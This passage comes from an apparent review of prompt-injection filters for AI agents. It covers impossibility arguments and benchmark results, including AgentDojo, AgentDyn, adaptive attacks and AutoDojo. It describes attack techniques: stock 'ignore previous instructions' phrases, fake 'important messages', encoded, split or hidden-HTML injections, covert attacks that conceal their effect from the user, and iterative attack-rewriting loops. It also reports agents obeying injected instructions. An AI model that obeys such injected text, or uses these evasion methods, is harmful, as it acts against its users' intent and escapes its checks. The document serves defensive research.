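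This is a single-author preprint, and its harmlessly worded injections asked for things like a translated or encoded reply, not a leaked document. Still, the fifth email is polite, contains nothing harmful and arrives among ordinary messages, which are the features that produced low scores in the preprint.

Biswas also left out of the test some injections that made everyday requests, such as recommending a book or summarising a report, which a classifier is arguably right to score low. That was reasonable, but it shows why the data is hard to label, since an everyday request such as forwarding an invoice can also be harmful.

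### What the text leaves out

The accountant's email in the inbox example suggested that a classifier cannot judge by wording alone. The table lists the cases for one sentence, "please forward the latest invoice to this address".

| Who wrote the email | The user asked for a summary | The user asked the assistant to deal with the mail |
|---|---|---|
| The user's accountant | The assistant should not forward it | The assistant should forward it |
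| A stranger | The assistant should not forward it | The assistant should not forward it |

The sentence is identical in all four cases, and only one of them calls for the invoice to go out. The general argument has three premises:

1. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on who gave it and what the user has allowed.
2. The text alone does not establish either fact. It may include a claim about them, but an attacker can write the same claim.
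3. A classifier that receives only the text gives identical texts identical scores.

When the same text is legitimate in one case and an attack in another, the classifier must get one of them wrong. More training data would not help, because the text does not contain the fact that distinguishes the two cases.

The first premise holds even when the sender is trusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, explains that the user's task and the organisation's policy limit any authority a source has. Its examples include an attacker inside the organisation who emails an instruction to an agent that is only supposed to summarise. The email comes from a genuine internal address, but that does not authorise the agent to follow the instruction.

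The second premise matters most when an email contains a claim that it is authorized. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of a travel refund request whose sender claims that the head of department has approved it. The danger lies in this claim of approval, which may be true.

They tested whether classifiers could detect such claims in 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause said that a policy or earlier agreement had already authorised the assistant to act. In the other, it was a neutral request, such as a note that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither email used the stock phrases of injection attacks.

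Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then measured how often a classifier gave a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The original Prompt Guard's rate was 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

Despite this result, a developer could probably train a classifier to separate the two versions by recognising claims of prior authorisation, since their wording differs systematically. But that classifier would flag the refund request whether or not the head of department had approved it, because it would detect the claim without determining whether it is true, which is what the user needs to know.

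The context argument matters more in practice if many attacks can look like legitimate messages and still work. Ye and colleagues' tests are somewhat reassuring, because most models they tested rarely obeyed a plain fake command in a web page. If an attacker has to add unusual wording to succeed, a classifier has something to detect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a less reassuring case, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that took the form of a routine follow-up email about company restructuring. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for broad research across the day's emails. According to OpenAI, input filters do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI gives no figures for that claim, but it operates a widely attacked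 agent and has seen many attempts.

### Showing the filter the user's task

The argument assumes that the filter receives only the text, and a developer can change that by giving it the user's request as well.

Several designs take this approach. Shi and colleagues say their guard model can use the user's task to spot instructions that don't fit it. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a monitoring model the task, the outside text and the agent's response, and treats an extra task in the response as a sign of injection. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) generates training data for a detector from realistic user requests and attack goals in a simulated bank. The injections are plain instructions with no suspicious framing, so the detector can't rely on the usual giveaway phrases.

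For the inbox example, this reply succeeds. A request for a summary rules out sending the invoice to anyone, so the filter doesn't even need to know who wrote the fifth email. But other cases need more information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a list from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by five features. In the inbox example, they are:

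- the sender of the request, a stranger
- the receiver of the information, the address in the email
- the subject, whose business the invoice describes
- the type of information, an invoice
- the condition that permits the flow, here whatever the user has delegated to the assistant

The user's task helps with the last of these, but only if the task is specific. If the user says "deal with my mail", the filter must still determine whether the sender is the accountant. The mail system may have reliable information about who the sender is, but it is less likely to have such information about whether the head of department approved a refund.

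Giving a model the user's task does not ensure that the model uses it well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a user's request, one of the user's emails and a tool for sending mail. When the user asked only for a summary, the model should never have sent a reply, but it sent one in 50% of cases with neutral emails and 54% with emails that claimed authority. The model was acting as the agent here, and a filter explicitly instructed to look for mismatches with the user's request might do better.

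A filter can also wrongly treat legitimate use of outside information as an attack. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, studied guardrails that estimate how far outside text influenced a proposed action. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a tool. The tool's response influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient. In an attack, the tool's response changes the recipient to Mallory.

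Ahad and colleagues built 24 sets of matched cases like this. They kept the action and the user's permission the same but moved one required detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool response. In all 24, the action then scored as more attack-like under the method they tested. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did. The score contained some information about attacks, but it could not be used to test whether the user had permitted an action.

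They also ran AgentWatcher on the matched cases. It distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged both, even when the agent was about to do exactly what the user wanted. AgentWatcher is instructed to report any injected text it finds, even if the agent's response is correct, which helps explain this result. That rule makes sense for detecting attacks, but if a platform stops the agent on every such report, an attacker can interrupt work at will. The 24 cases are artificial, so they can't show how often this would happen in normal use.

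Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. For any action, an attacker can invent a circumstance that would justify it, such as an approval, or an important client who will leave unless the assistant replies. An agent that accepts such claims lets the attacker succeed, while one that rejects them all blocks legitimate requests whenever the claims are true. The argument applies only to claims the agent cannot check. It does not apply to an approval, for example, if the program can look it up in a record that the attacker cannot write to.

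### When the agent's model can read more than the filter

The context argument applies even if the filter understands every word. A different problem arises when an attack reaches the agent's model in a form that the filter can't interpret. Filters are often much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to be fast and cheap, and this leaves several kinds of gap:

- Encoded text. Microsoft's Spotlighting works only because the agent's model can read base-64. An attacker can rely on the same ability, while a small classifier may find only a meaningless string.
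- Other languages. A large model may follow an instruction in a language that barely appeared in the classifier's training data.
- Images. If the agent's model accepts images and the classifier accepts only text, the classifier never receives words that appear in a picture.
- Split text. *The Devil is in the Context* describes attacks in which someone places complementary parts in several inputs, for the agent to combine while it does its task. A filter that scores each tool response alone, as in Dhouib and colleagues' set-up, never has the whole instruction in front of it.

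A filter can also miss an injection because it reads a different version of the page than the agent does. For example, browsers don't display HTML comments, so a filter that scans only the visible text will miss an instruction hidden in one, but an agent that reads the page's source code will see it. A developer can close this gap without improving the filter, by giving it the same input as the agent.

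Shi and colleagues' tests of guard models of different sizes show that the model's ability also matters. With Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, their filter flagged 63% of clean tool responses. When they let the same model reason before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made almost no errors of either kind. The test used ordinary readable injections, so the small model probably failed at judging the text rather than decoding it. Larger guards are not a complete answer, though, because Biswas found that a general model acting as judge missed harmlessly worded injections just as the small classifiers did.

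The obvious way to close the gap is to use a guard as capable as the agent's model, or the same model. The guard can then decode whatever the agent can, provided it receives the same images and combination of documents. This requires an additional large-model call on every tool response.

Another approach looks for signs of injection inside the agent's own model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares detectors that use a model's activations or attention weights, which are internal values computed as it processes text. If the model has decoded a hidden instruction, these values may show traces of it even when the raw text looked meaningless to a separate filter. A detector that needs part of the model's response runs too late to screen the input, so it can only support monitoring or a delayed intervention. Developers who use a model through an API normally can't access its internals,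 but the company that runs the model could offer such a detector by default.

The fifth email is in plain English, so none of these gaps explains why a classifier might miss it. Replacing Prompt Guard 2 with the most capable model available would make encoded attacks harder, but the developer would still need to tell that model what the user had asked for.

### Undecidability

Two groups of researchers have proved formal limits on filtering. Both worked mainly on harmful content rather than injection, so applying their theorems to an agent's filter takes some care.

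Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function that passes permissible text unchanged and replaces everything else. They distinguish rules about form, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning. Their first result is that no filter can always enforce a rule about meaning correctly when the text describes a computer program. To pass harmless programs and stop harmful ones, a filter must judge what each program computes. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial question about what a program computes is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

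The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not technically apply" to real systems, where inputs and memory are limited. They argue that the difficulty remains in practice and point to the long struggle to detect malicious software.

Their second result doesn't assume unlimited length, but it covers only a model's output. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation the user requests, such as a cipher, and the user may know how to reverse it. Suppose also that a forbidden text remains forbidden after encoding, since the user can recover it. For any forbidden text and any permitted text of limited length, some reversible transformation turns the first into the second. The permitted text might therefore be an encoded version of the forbidden one, and a consistent filter would have to forbid it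 too. This holds for every permitted text, so the filter must allow everything or forbid everything.

When an agent runs code it has read, such as a script downloaded from a stranger's page, Rice's theorem applies directly, at least to an idealised version of the problem. The theorem's connection to an email in ordinary prose is loose. Even a perfect prediction of what would happen if the assistant obeyed the fifth email would show only that the invoice goes to a certain address, not whether the user wants that.

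The output result assumes that the recipient of the text is cooperating with whoever chose the encoding. This fits jailbreaking, where the user plays both roles. In the inbox example, the user is honest and has no secret cipher, so the result doesn't apply to the summary. It does apply to data sent to the attacker. If an injection causes the agent to encode the invoice before sending it, a filter that looks for invoice-like text in outgoing messages may find nothing, and the attacker can decode the message.

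### Prompt filtering and cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. For any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there exist a language model and a way of generating adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output and no such filter can tell them from the innocent ones.

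The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which lock a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the maker multiplies two large primes to get n and picks a random number r, and the solver must compute r^(2^t) modulo n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must square r repeatedly, t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The maker can create the puzzle quickly by using the primes to shrink the exponent.

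The attack in the proof then runs as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random data.
2. Language models make random choices as they produce text. The attacker uses the innocent prompt generator but puts this data in place of its random choices. The result is a normal-looking prompt.
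3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it has no means of telling the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals. Most importantly, the target is a model that the researchers designed to recover and obey hidden messages. Ball and colleagues accept that this model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

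They also proved versions for slower and more powerful filters, but these require a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses. Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts within a permitted set of changes instead of rejecting them, and it relies on a hidden mark that survives those edits.

This result applies to injection more readily than the one on undecidability. The construction works whatever the hidden instruction is about, so the instruction could tell an agent to forward an invoice, and the innocent prompts could be innocent emails. The model would also have to follow instructions that it recovered from a tool response. But the theorem shows only that there is some model that no fast filter can protect. Nobody has shown that the models on today's platforms behave like the one in the proof, and if they don't, the hidden instruction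 has no effect. For a developer, the theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to make any model safe, however the model works. It doesn't predict Prompt Guard 2's error rate on real email.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

Impossibility theorems of this kind concern the worst case, so a filter falls short if any possible attack would get through, even if it stops every attack that anyone actually tries. Antivirus software has the same limitation. No program can recognise all malicious software, but antivirus software remains useful because much malicious software is easy to recognise. Glukhov and colleagues likewise still see a role for filtering in language models. They recommend treating it as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring to reduce the damage from whatever gets through.

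An imperfect filter can still prevent many attacks from succeeding. Dhouib and colleagues found that running Prompt Guard 2 on tool responses cut the success rate of one benchmark's fixed attacks on Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 16.1%.

The context argument describes the more pressing limit for someone choosing a default filter, even though it has the least mathematics behind it. Ball and colleagues' attack needs a specially built model, but anyone can write a polite email asking for an invoice. A filter that receives only that email has no sound basis for stopping it.

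## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

Only experiments can show how often filters miss attacks. The simplest experiment plants a fixed list of attacks in text that an agent will read, then counts how many succeed with and without the filter. In these tests, filters range from nearly perfect to useless. Much of the difference comes from how the attacks are worded and what the agent has to do to finish its task.

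### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that many later studies of filters use. It simulates a Slack messaging system, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage. The agent gets working tools in each environment, but they affect only the simulation, so it can empty a bank account without harming anyone.

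The researchers wrote 97 tasks for users, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for attackers, such as sending a security code to an outside address. They paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gave 629 cases. A later version has 949, because the workspace grew from 240 cases to 560. Each case runs in three steps:

1. The program inserts the attacker's text into something the agent must read to do its task, such as an email or a file. It can do this reliably because each task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it.
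2. The agent works on the user's request as usual.
3. Two short pieces of code inspect the result. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo reports attack success alongside task success, the share of user tasks that the agent completes with or without an attack in progress.

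An attack's success also depends heavily on the wording around the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o as the agent, a bare to-do note succeeded in about 4% of cases, and orders to ignore all previous instructions succeeded in 5% to 6%. A note that posed as an important message from the user succeeded in about 48%, but addressing the user by the wrong name roughly halved that rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a detector from the security company Protect AI. The detector scanned every tool response and ended the run if it flagged anything. The attack success rate fell to about 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful.

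### A large model as the filter

PromptArmor, the filter that prompts a general-purpose model to find and delete injected text, has some of the best results on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues tested it on the benchmark's 629 cases with an agent based on GPT-4.1. They tried four attack wordings and counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of them worked.

| Guard model | Clean tool responses flagged | Injections missed | Attack success | Task success under attack |
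|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.4% |

Task success rose because the agent still received the rest of each text. The Protect AI detector did far worse in the same test, flagging 28% of clean tool responses and missing 22% of injections.

False alarms at that rate add up over a run. If each clean tool response had an independent 28% chance of being flagged, a task with three such responses would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with seven would have about a 90% chance.

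Shi and colleagues checked whether a guard model might do well because AgentDojo was in its training data. They gave GPT-4.1 the start of each AgentDojo sample and compared its continuation with the real text. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close matches. They also note that GPT-3.5, which came out before AgentDojo, cut attack success to 7% when used as a guard.

This is fairly good evidence that the guards had not memorised the test cases. They may still have been trained on the attack wordings, since prompts telling models to ignore previous instructions have circulated since 2022.

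### Tasks that depend on outside instructions

AgentDojo is an easy test for filters in one respect, because its emails and web pages rarely contain legitimate instructions. A filter can flag almost anything that sounds like a command without interfering with the agent's task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes this shortcut.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, set in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. In every task, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice to fetch a verification code from the inbox. The tasks average about seven steps, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo.

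Li and colleagues also put attacks only where an outsider could plausibly add text. In one AgentDojo case, the planted text is in the main text of a harmless person's website, so it is hard to tell whether the owner wrote it. The equivalent text in AgentDyn is in an advertisement.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the Protect AI detector reduced attack success from 38% to 0.9%. But with the detector on, the agent completed none of the 60 tasks when there was no attack. With PIGuard, another small classifier, it completed 10% of them.

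Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, did not reduce task success when there was no attack, but it lowered attack success only from 38% to 27%. Task success during attacks fell from 56% to 21% because the filter again discarded the whole of any tool response it flagged.

### Prompt Guard 2 and the Protect AI detector in later tests

Dhouib and colleagues (October 2026) tested the Prompt Guard 2 filter with two open models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. It cut attack success by more than half for both models on AgentDojo, but by less than a third on AgentDyn. Adding the filter did not change Gemma's scores on five other benchmarks, which test tool use without attacks.

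Dhouib and colleagues' own method, RAISED, uses no filter and instead trains the agent's model to respond to text containing an injection as it would to the same text without one. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate against Gemma to 1.0%, far below the rate with Prompt Guard 2, and increased task success under attack to 80.5%. The comparison may overstate RAISED's advantage, because Dhouib and colleagues were testing their own method and the attacks weren't adapted to it. Still, the results suggest that training the agent's model can achieve more than adding a small classifier in front of it. Developers who use a model through an API usually can't retrain it this way, but the company that makes the model can.

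In August 2026, *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee) tested the Protect AI detector on AgentDojo's 949 cases with four agent models. It separated covert attacks, which leave no trace in the agent's final answer, from overt ones, which the user could notice. In the inbox example, the attack is covert if the summary of the morning's mail does not mention the forwarded invoice.

An agent's final answer tends to describe whatever it did last. Lee and colleagues therefore designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task after it has achieved the attacker's goal. With no filter, this attack succeeded in 55% of cases on the model Qwen3-235B, and in 36% of cases it succeeded in a way that would have given the user no warning. The detector reduced those figures to 12% and 8%, so the user would still have had no warning of most of the attacks that succeeded.

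The next table compares the filters across these studies. Task success is the share of user tasks the agent completed during attacks. Each pair of figures shows the result without the filter, then with it.

| Study | Filter | Agent model | Benchmark and cases | Attack success (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, 629 | 54.5 → 0.0 | 64.3 → 72.0 |
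| Shi and colleagues | Protect AI | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, 629 | 54.5 → 18.9 | 64.3 → 29.7 |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 | Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo, at least 629 | 39.5 → 16.1 | 64.0 → 42.9 |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDojo, at least 629 | 11.7 → 5.7 | 39.9 → 35.2 |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 | Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn, 560 | 53.4 → 37.9 | 55.5 → 34.1 |
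| Dhouib and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | AgentDyn, 560 | 17.6 → 12.8 | 19.6 → 15.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 | GPT-4o | AgentDyn, 560 | 37.8 → 27.2 | 55.5 → 20.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Protect AI | GPT-4o | AgentDyn, 560 | 37.8 → 0.9 | 55.5 → 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues | PIGuard | GPT-4o | AgentDyn, 560 | 37.8 → 1.7 | 55.5 → 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, "important message" attack | Protect AI | Qwen3-235B | AgentDojo, 949 | 37.6 → 7.4 | 55.2 → not reported |
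| Lee and colleagues, covert attack | Protect AI | Qwen3-235B | AgentDojo, 949 | 55.4 → 12.4 | 35.1 → not reported |

Only PromptArmor lowered attack success while raising task success. The small classifiers all lowered task success wherever the studies measured it. PromptArmor does not appear in the AgentDyn results, and its advantage might shrink on tasks that depend on outside instructions.

### Stock phrases and plain requests

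InjecAgent, an older benchmark with 1,054 cases, provides the clearest evidence of what these classifiers recognise. In its base version, the attacker just makes a request. The enhanced version adds a stock order to ignore all previous instructions. Dhouib and colleagues ran Prompt Guard 2 on both versions with Nemotron as the agent. The filter cut attack success from 33.7% to 0.2% on the enhanced version, but only from 26.7% to 24.7% on the base version, where almost every attack that worked without the filter also worked with it.

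Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern with a different filter, the Protect AI detector. Depending on the agent model, it removed 86% to 100% of the successful attacks that used an order to ignore previous instructions, but only 41% to 62% of those that used a bare to-do note. The second range is rough because the to-do notes succeeded in just 26 to 37 of the 949 cases even without the filter.

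The fifth email is a plain request, so these results suggest a small classifier would probably let it through. Whether the agent then obeys depends on the model. Nemotron obeyed plain requests in more than a quarter of cases, and Gemma in 1%.

Lee and colleagues also tested Task Shield, which compares each proposed tool call with the user's task and blocks calls that don't serve it. The to-do notes succeeded in 0.2% to 0.4% of cases with Task Shield, compared with 1.1% to 2.3% with the detector. This advantage is expected of a check on the agent's actions, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the covert attack succeeded more often with Task Shield (20% of cases) than with the detector (7%).

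### Why stopping known wording still helps

Many attackers have little reason to write new attacks. Copying a published one is easy, and someone who plants the same text on hundreds of web pages can't tailor it to each reader. Li and colleagues kept personal details out of their injections because real attackers usually target many people at once.

If a large share of real attempts are copies of this kind, a filter that recognises stock phrases could stop most of them with little computation. It would also force attackers to write and test their own wording. Blocked attempts can also help the developer by showing that someone is targeting the agent.

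A default filter for clumsy attacks is most useful to developers whose models resist them poorly. Orders to ignore previous instructions succeeded in only 3% to 9% of cases on the four models Lee and colleagues tested without any defence, so there were few successful attacks for a filter to prevent. On Nemotron, however, the filter prevented attacks in about a third of InjecAgent's enhanced cases.

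### What a fixed test cannot show

In all of these tests, the attacks predate the defence. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so anyone who builds a filter can run it against the benchmark's attacks and adjust it until the score improves. Real attackers can adjust to the filter in turn, but a fixed set of attacks can't. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in the original paper that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new ones. Shi and colleagues claim that PromptArmor withstands attacks tuned against it, but their benchmark scores can't establish that.

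A high score may also reflect training on similar text. Developers commonly train injection classifiers on pairs of ordinary text and attack text, and the attack text typically includes stock orders to ignore previous instructions. A test that reuses those phrases partly measures whether the classifier recognises phrases from its training data. That would explain the gap between the two versions of InjecAgent, though these orders may simply be easier to spot than polite requests.

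The agent's model can have the same advantage. Li and colleagues suspect that developers trained many newer models on the standard attack wordings, so they based their main comparison on slightly older ones. Without a filter, the "important message" attack on AgentDyn succeeded in only 0.4% of cases on GPT-5-mini, 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% on GPT-5.1. These models may resist attacks in general, or they may have learned to recognise this one. Either way, a filter can improve the score only slightly, so the benchmark is a poor measure of a filter's value on such models.

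A single average also hides the cases where the agent is most exposed. Lee and colleagues' covert attack succeeded against Qwen3-235B in 55% of all cases without a filter, but the rate varied widely by environment:

- 96% in the Slack environment
- 89% in the bank
- 82% in the travel agency
- 33% in the workspace

The workspace environment supplies 59% of the cases in the 949-case version, so it lowers the average. If each environment counted equally, the average would be 75%. With the original mix of 629 cases and the same rate in each environment, it would be about 67%. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. A developer building a banking agent would learn more from the bank's score than from the average.

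Attack success also depends on how many wordings an attacker can try. With the Protect AI detector in place, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time in the 2024 study, which used one wording, and 19% of the time in Shi and colleagues' test, which counted a success if any of four wordings worked. The two studies used different agent models, so the number of wordings may not explain the whole difference.

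## Tests with attackers who adapt to the filter

In a 2026 test on GPT-4o-mini, the small classifier PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the attacks succeeded after a program rewrote them over six rounds. Researchers call such a test adaptive because the attacker changes the text in response to how the defended agent behaves.

### How an adaptive test runs

According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most adaptive attacks repeat four steps:

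1. Propose. The attacker writes one or more injections for a fixed goal, such as getting the email assistant to forward an invoice.
2. Score. The tester plants each injection where the agent will read it, runs the agent with its filter on, and records what happens.
3. Select. The attacker keeps the injections that came closest to working.
4. Update. The attacker uses them to write the next batch.

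The loop ends when an injection works or the attacker runs out of tries. The attacker can be a person but is more often a program. Some programs use a language model to rewrite the injection, some train a model to write injections, and some choose individual tokens using the target model's gradients.

An injection has to pass the filter and also make the agent act on it, and these requirements can conflict. A blander email is more likely to pass the filter, but the agent may then treat it as information and do nothing.

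An attacker's strength depends on how many tries they get and what they learn from each one. In the inbox example, a weak attacker learns only whether the invoice arrived. A strong attacker sees the filter's score for the email and every tool call the agent made, so they can tell whether the filter blocked the email or the agent ignored it.

### Twelve defences against a well-resourced attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the results of attacks on twelve defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Four were filters: the Protect AI detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's hosted service, Model Armor.

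The filters were tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the injections. After each try, it received the agent's output, the filter's verdict and confidence score, and a mark out of ten from a second model. Up to 800 tries were allowed per case.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except in the last column, which shows results with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter.

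| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Nasr and colleagues say the first three filters were broken more than 90% of the time, although two of the figures are exactly 90%. PIGuard was broken less often, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a filter.

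These percentages count a case as a success if any of up to 800 tries worked, so they don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails get through. The median number of tries, which covers only the successful cases, gives a better idea of what the filters achieved. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker needed roughly two to four times as many tries with the filters. That could matter against someone who has to send each try to a real inbox, but it hardly slows down a program.

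The GPT-5 Mini results also show how badly a fixed test can mislead. With no filter, the attack success rate was 0% under the fixed attack and 75% under the adaptive one. Prompt Guard 2 left the 75% rate unchanged. The rate with Protect AI's detector was slightly higher than with no filter, but it comes from a smaller set of cases. The detector wrongly flagged some of the secrets the attacker was after as attacks and deleted them, so the researchers excluded those cases.

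Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful. They were written to look like company policies or routine steps that the assistant had to finish before answering the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector could not flag such text out of context without raising many more false alarms. The fifth email is hard to flag for the same reason.

Most of the other eight defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 96% of the time, up from 2% in its developers' own test. Repeating the user's request after the outside text, or marking that text with delimiters, left attack success rates at 95% or above on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

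The delimiter method is a version of Spotlighting, but the result doesn't transfer directly to Microsoft Foundry, where Spotlighting encodes the document in base-64.

### What human attackers achieved

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges had a user's task and an attacker's goal. Participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

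Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. Participants produced hundreds of successful injections across all the filters, including 123 against filters in what the researchers call the strictest setting.

On 29 cases that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% within 800 tries, and the participants as a group succeeded in all 29. But the comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people might attempt a case that the program attempted once. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

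On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard 2 and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Participants chose which challenges to attempt and how often, so the two rates may reflect different people with different amounts of practice, and comparing them doesn't measure how much protection the filter gave.

The agent's model had a large effect here too. In the challenge with the Protect AI detector, the attack success rate on GPT-5 rounded to 0.0% of submissions with or without the detector. The researchers say somebody beat every challenge, which would have taken a great many attempts.

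### AutoDojo's smaller budget

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests filters against a more ordinary attacker. The benchmark, released in June 2026 and since revised, gives the attacker no scores and no view of the agent. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running, but it knows from the public literature how the main types work. After each round, it learns only how many times the injection succeeded.

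The program runs six rounds for each goal. In each round, a language model uses a ranking of earlier attempts to analyze why some did better, then writes one new injection. The program tries that injection on every user request in the test that leads the agent to read the planted text. This is harder than attacking one known request, because the same words have to work whatever the user asked for.

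Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel environments, which supply 389 cases. They left out the workspace environment because their agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Three of the filters they tested score a tool response one sentence at a time and delete only the sentences they flag. The fourth, DataFilter, is a language model that takes the user's request and the tool response, then returns the response without any injection it detects.

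The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The last four rows are system-level defences, which restrict the agent's actions instead of screening what it reads.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
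| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues didn't allow it to reuse any of the attacks it started from, even when nothing new worked better. A real attacker could use an old attack, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate of the risk.

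Prompt Guard 2 barely reduced either kind of attack. The other three filters appeared strong against fixed attacks but were much weaker once the wording changed. The system-level defences resisted attacks best, though with CaMeL the agent completed fewer than half the tasks it completed without a defence. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an outside test of its result would be useful.

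The 28.0% for PIGuard also averages over very different environments. The rate was 56.3% in the bank, 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel. One bank case shows why the filter failed. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed attack puts an order to the assistant in that file, and PIGuard deletes almost all of it. AutoDojo's version contains no order and looks like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard passes it unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker because the user asked it to pay the bill.

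The user's wording affects how well a filter works. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, 31% where the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 54% where the user had left the action itself to the outside text. The last group has only 24 cases, but the Protect AI detector showed the same pattern.

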